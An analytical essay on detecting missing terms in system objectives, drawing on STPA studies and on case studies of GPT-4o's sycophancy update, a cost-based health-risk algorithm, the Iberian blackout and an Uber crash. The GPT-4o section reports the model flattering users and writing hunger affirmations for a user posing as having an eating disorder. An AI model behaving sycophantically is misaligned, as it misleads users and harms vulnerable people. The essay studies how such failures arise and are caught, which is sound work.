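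*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a less formal trial with NRC staff. It included six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, which 59 people attended. The participants ranged from summer recruits to engineers with more than 20 years of experience. They used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

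This suggests that people can learn the method fairly quickly, but the evidence has the same selection problem as the fertiliser plant case, since the flaws were ones that the older methods had missed. The participants also had help from an STPA expert, and an expert who knows where a flaw is can guide a group towards it without meaning to. The staff wrote that they did not understand well what affects the quality of an STPA analysis, and that they wanted to find out on a real project how much the result depends on who carries it out.

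### Whether two teams would find the same hazards

If the result depends heavily on the team, one team's success is weak evidence that the next team will succeed. Thomas and colleagues list as a finding that a small team with varied backgrounds "can achieve consistent results", but they give no measure of agreement. An NRC study had a more suitable design. It covered human reliability analysis, a neighbouring field in which analysts predict how likely operators are to make mistakes. Two teams applied each of four methods, and researchers compared the predictions with the performance of real crews. Having two teams for each method lets researchers separate differences between methods from differences between teams, which was not possible in either blind test of STPA.

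Two independent teams would also help with the missing list of hazards, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total. Suppose team A finds 30 hazards, team B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has found 12 of B's 20, or 60%. If it has found the same share of all the hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 between them, so about 12 remain to be found. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

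The estimate assumes that the hazards one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find, which is often false. Obvious hazards appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If another 25 hazards lie outside both teams' training, neither team will find them, and the calculation will still give a total of 50. A team of nurses and a team of robotics engineers would therefore be a better pair for the scratching robot than two teams of engineers. A language model could be a cheap extra team, but two models trained on similar text may well miss the same hazards.

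### From plant controllers to objectives

The plant studies are most relevant to objectives when the fault was a missing requirement. Thomas cites several studies that trace most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers specified but the specification was wrong. An objective is a requirement in numerical form, and an engineer can just as easily leave water or force out of it.

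STPA should find hazards almost as well when a system's policy is learned, because an analyst can write a limit on force without predicting how the policy might exceed it. Someone must then check each hazard against the objective. If a team identifies 80% of the hazards that matter and correctly recognises, for 90% of those, whether a term in the objective covers them, it would detect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the omissions. In the sepsis project, the failure was in checking the hazard against the objective.

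Researchers could measure both steps with a reward whose omission is already known. For the scratching robot, they could give several teams a description of the task and ask for a list of hazards, then show them the published formula and ask which hazards it fails to penalise. Some teams should receive a version of the formula that properly penalises force, to show how often teams report a gap that isn't there. None of the teams could have heard about the 3 kilonewtons beforehand.

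## Released systems whose objective had left something out

Released systems approximate the experiment proposed for the scratching robot, because their objectives had real gaps and people had examined some of them before release without knowing what was missing. The best-documented cases involve a chatbot, an algorithm that allocates medical care, and a power grid.

### A chatbot that learned to please

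On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In one example from DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

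OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the objective combined several weighted reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

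The fault was therefore at least partly that users' ratings had the wrong weight. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 6 + 0.7w and 5 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 5.

OpenAI does not say whether the main signal measured sycophancy or just happened to favour less sycophantic answers, for instance because they were more accurate. If it just happened to favour them, the objective had omitted sycophancy all along, and the omission became harmful only when a new term favoured sycophantic answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes another omission, attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up, for example,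 shows that someone liked an answer but not whether the advice helped them a month later.

### The checks on GPT-4o

Before release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

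That trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the trial.

The most useful warning came from experts who spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial had been favourable, and later called that decision wrong. Of the four techniques, the experts' testing most resembles inspecting high-reward behaviour.

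OpenAI already had reason to look for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Its staff had discussed the risk, its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have shown that no test covered sycophancy. OpenAI could also have tested the new reward signal on pairs of honest and flattering answers, much as researchers do with reward models. It does not report doing either.

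By Sunday 27 April, two days after OpenAI completed the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to give spot checks more influence and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in the objective and adjust training to discourage sycophancy. The new tests guard against a repeat of this failure, and relying more on testers' judgement could also help with a missing quantity that nobody has yet identified.

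### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, 2024), so the systems use algorithms to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms.

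The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the following year. Its objective rewarded accurate cost predictions and did not measure illness directly. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration for the programme. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether the programme would help them.

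Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Their audit had three parts:

1. Compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.
2. Compare the costs of those patients.
3. Train new algorithms to predict other outcomes, and see which patients they select.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But their costs were almost the same. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

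The algorithm had therefore learned to predict cost well, but cost was a misleading guide to illness because untreated illness adds little to it. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including poverty, poor access to transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

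The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### An attribution test for the health algorithm

The third part of the audit helps show whether the objective or the training was at fault. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms on the same kind of data and looked at the patients each put in the top 3%:

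| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing patients by predicted cost captures more of the total cost than choosing them by predicted illness, but it misses more illness. An objective that rewards finding expensive patients therefore scores the cost-based selection higher. The fault was in the objective, so training the model to predict cost more accurately would not have fixed it.

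This counts as an omission if the designers predicted cost in order to save money, which was one of the programme's aims. In that case, the objective had no term for medical need. If they meant predicted cost to represent medical need, they tried to include need but measured it badly.

Doctors could have corrected the selection, but they made little difference. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the sickest among them would have made it 26.9%.

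### Whether the audit could have come first

Obermeyer and colleagues do not describe the manufacturer's own checks before release, but they mention a 2016 comparison in which the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Like OpenAI's user trial, that comparison used the same measure of success as the objective.

A developer could have run essentially the same audit before any hospital used the algorithm, by scoring patients from old insurance claims and looking up their health in the following year. An early audit would have been simpler, because the extra care could not yet have affected anyone's health.

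After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The audit might not have needed much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict, and reported that it worked on the same problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, the researchers already knew which groups and outcomes to compare.

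Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, but someone still had to connect that fact with the decision to predict cost. Analysts could have started a hazard analysis from the loss "a very ill patient gets no extra help" and asked how such a patient could get a low score. They might then have thought of untreated illness, but that answer is much easier to think of once it is known.

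### Power plants that did not respond to voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. The power plants involved followed fixed rules and did not learn from rewards, but one common rule left out voltage.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. When a plant absorbs reactive power, the voltage around it falls. Most renewable plants in Spain used a fixed power factor, which means that

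Q = kP

where P is the useful power the plant supplies, Q is its reactive power and k is a constant. The rule has no term for voltage. Suppose a plant supplies 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is already too high and the grid needs it to absorb more.

According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, generators then disconnected as the voltage rose. They stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW of generation in 20 seconds. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

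The panel lists the renewable plants' lack of response to voltage among the causes, but stresses that there was no single cause. Some conventional plants also did too little to control voltage, and faced no economic consequence for it. Operators had to switch on other voltage-control equipment by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, a minute before the blackout. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The investigation therefore supports the claim that ignoring voltage contributed to the blackout, but not the claim that this alone would have caused one. The chair of ENTSO-E's board, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy.

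Engineers knew about this gap before the blackout. According to slides from EPRI (2025), Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage, but had not used that ability. The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the power companies' association also claims weak voltage control had already set off several warnings. The association represents companies that are disputing blame for the blackout with the grid operator, so this claim needs independent support.

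According to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the panel's recommendations include having solar plants help control voltage. The difficulty in this case was acting on the missing quantity in time, rather than finding it.

### A fatal crash with a less important omission

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's braking rule ignored a safety quantity.

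When avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited one second in case it was a false alarm and to give the human operator time to take over. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The rule gave no weight to reducing the speed at which the car hit someone, much like the published driving rewards that penalise every collision equally.

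The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads. But the omission probably made little difference to this crash, in which the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and waited for one second, which left 0.2 seconds. Braking at the permitted 7 metres per second squared for that time would have reduced the car's speed by only 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 metres per second, or about 3 miles per hour.

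The one-second wait and the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path mattered more. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

An auditor could have found the missing quantity by looking at the car's original equipment. Volvo's emergency braking system could reduce the severity of a collision, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and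 kept Volvo's system on.

### What public failures leave out

These cases show that ordinary checks can miss an important quantity even when people already have evidence about it. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because, like accident records, they include only what earlier checks missed, and developers seldom publish the omissions they catch. Suppose one company catches 99 of 100 omissions and another catches one of two. Each releases one flawed system, so their public records look the same.

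OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It explained why its checks failed on the update it withdrew, but not how many problems the same checks had caught in other updates. It also didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. Their warning in April 2025 carried little information if they felt uneasy about nine updates in ten, but was a much stronger reason to delay if they rarely did.

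Public cases also overrepresent harm that people can see. ChatGPT users noticed the flattery within days, but a patient who never receives an offer of extra care may not know that an algorithm played a part. Obermeyer and colleagues could find that harm because they had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, which companies usually keep private. Official investigators tend to start from a crash or a blackout, so they are unlikely to find an omission that causes harm nobody notices. The number of omissions that escaped the checks is therefore also unknown.

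These failures also don't show which technique works best, because none of the accounts describes a formal hazard analysis of the objective or a search for the quantity that turned out to be missing. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing every omission they find before release, along with the technique that found it, the techniques that missed it and the false alarms each technique raised.
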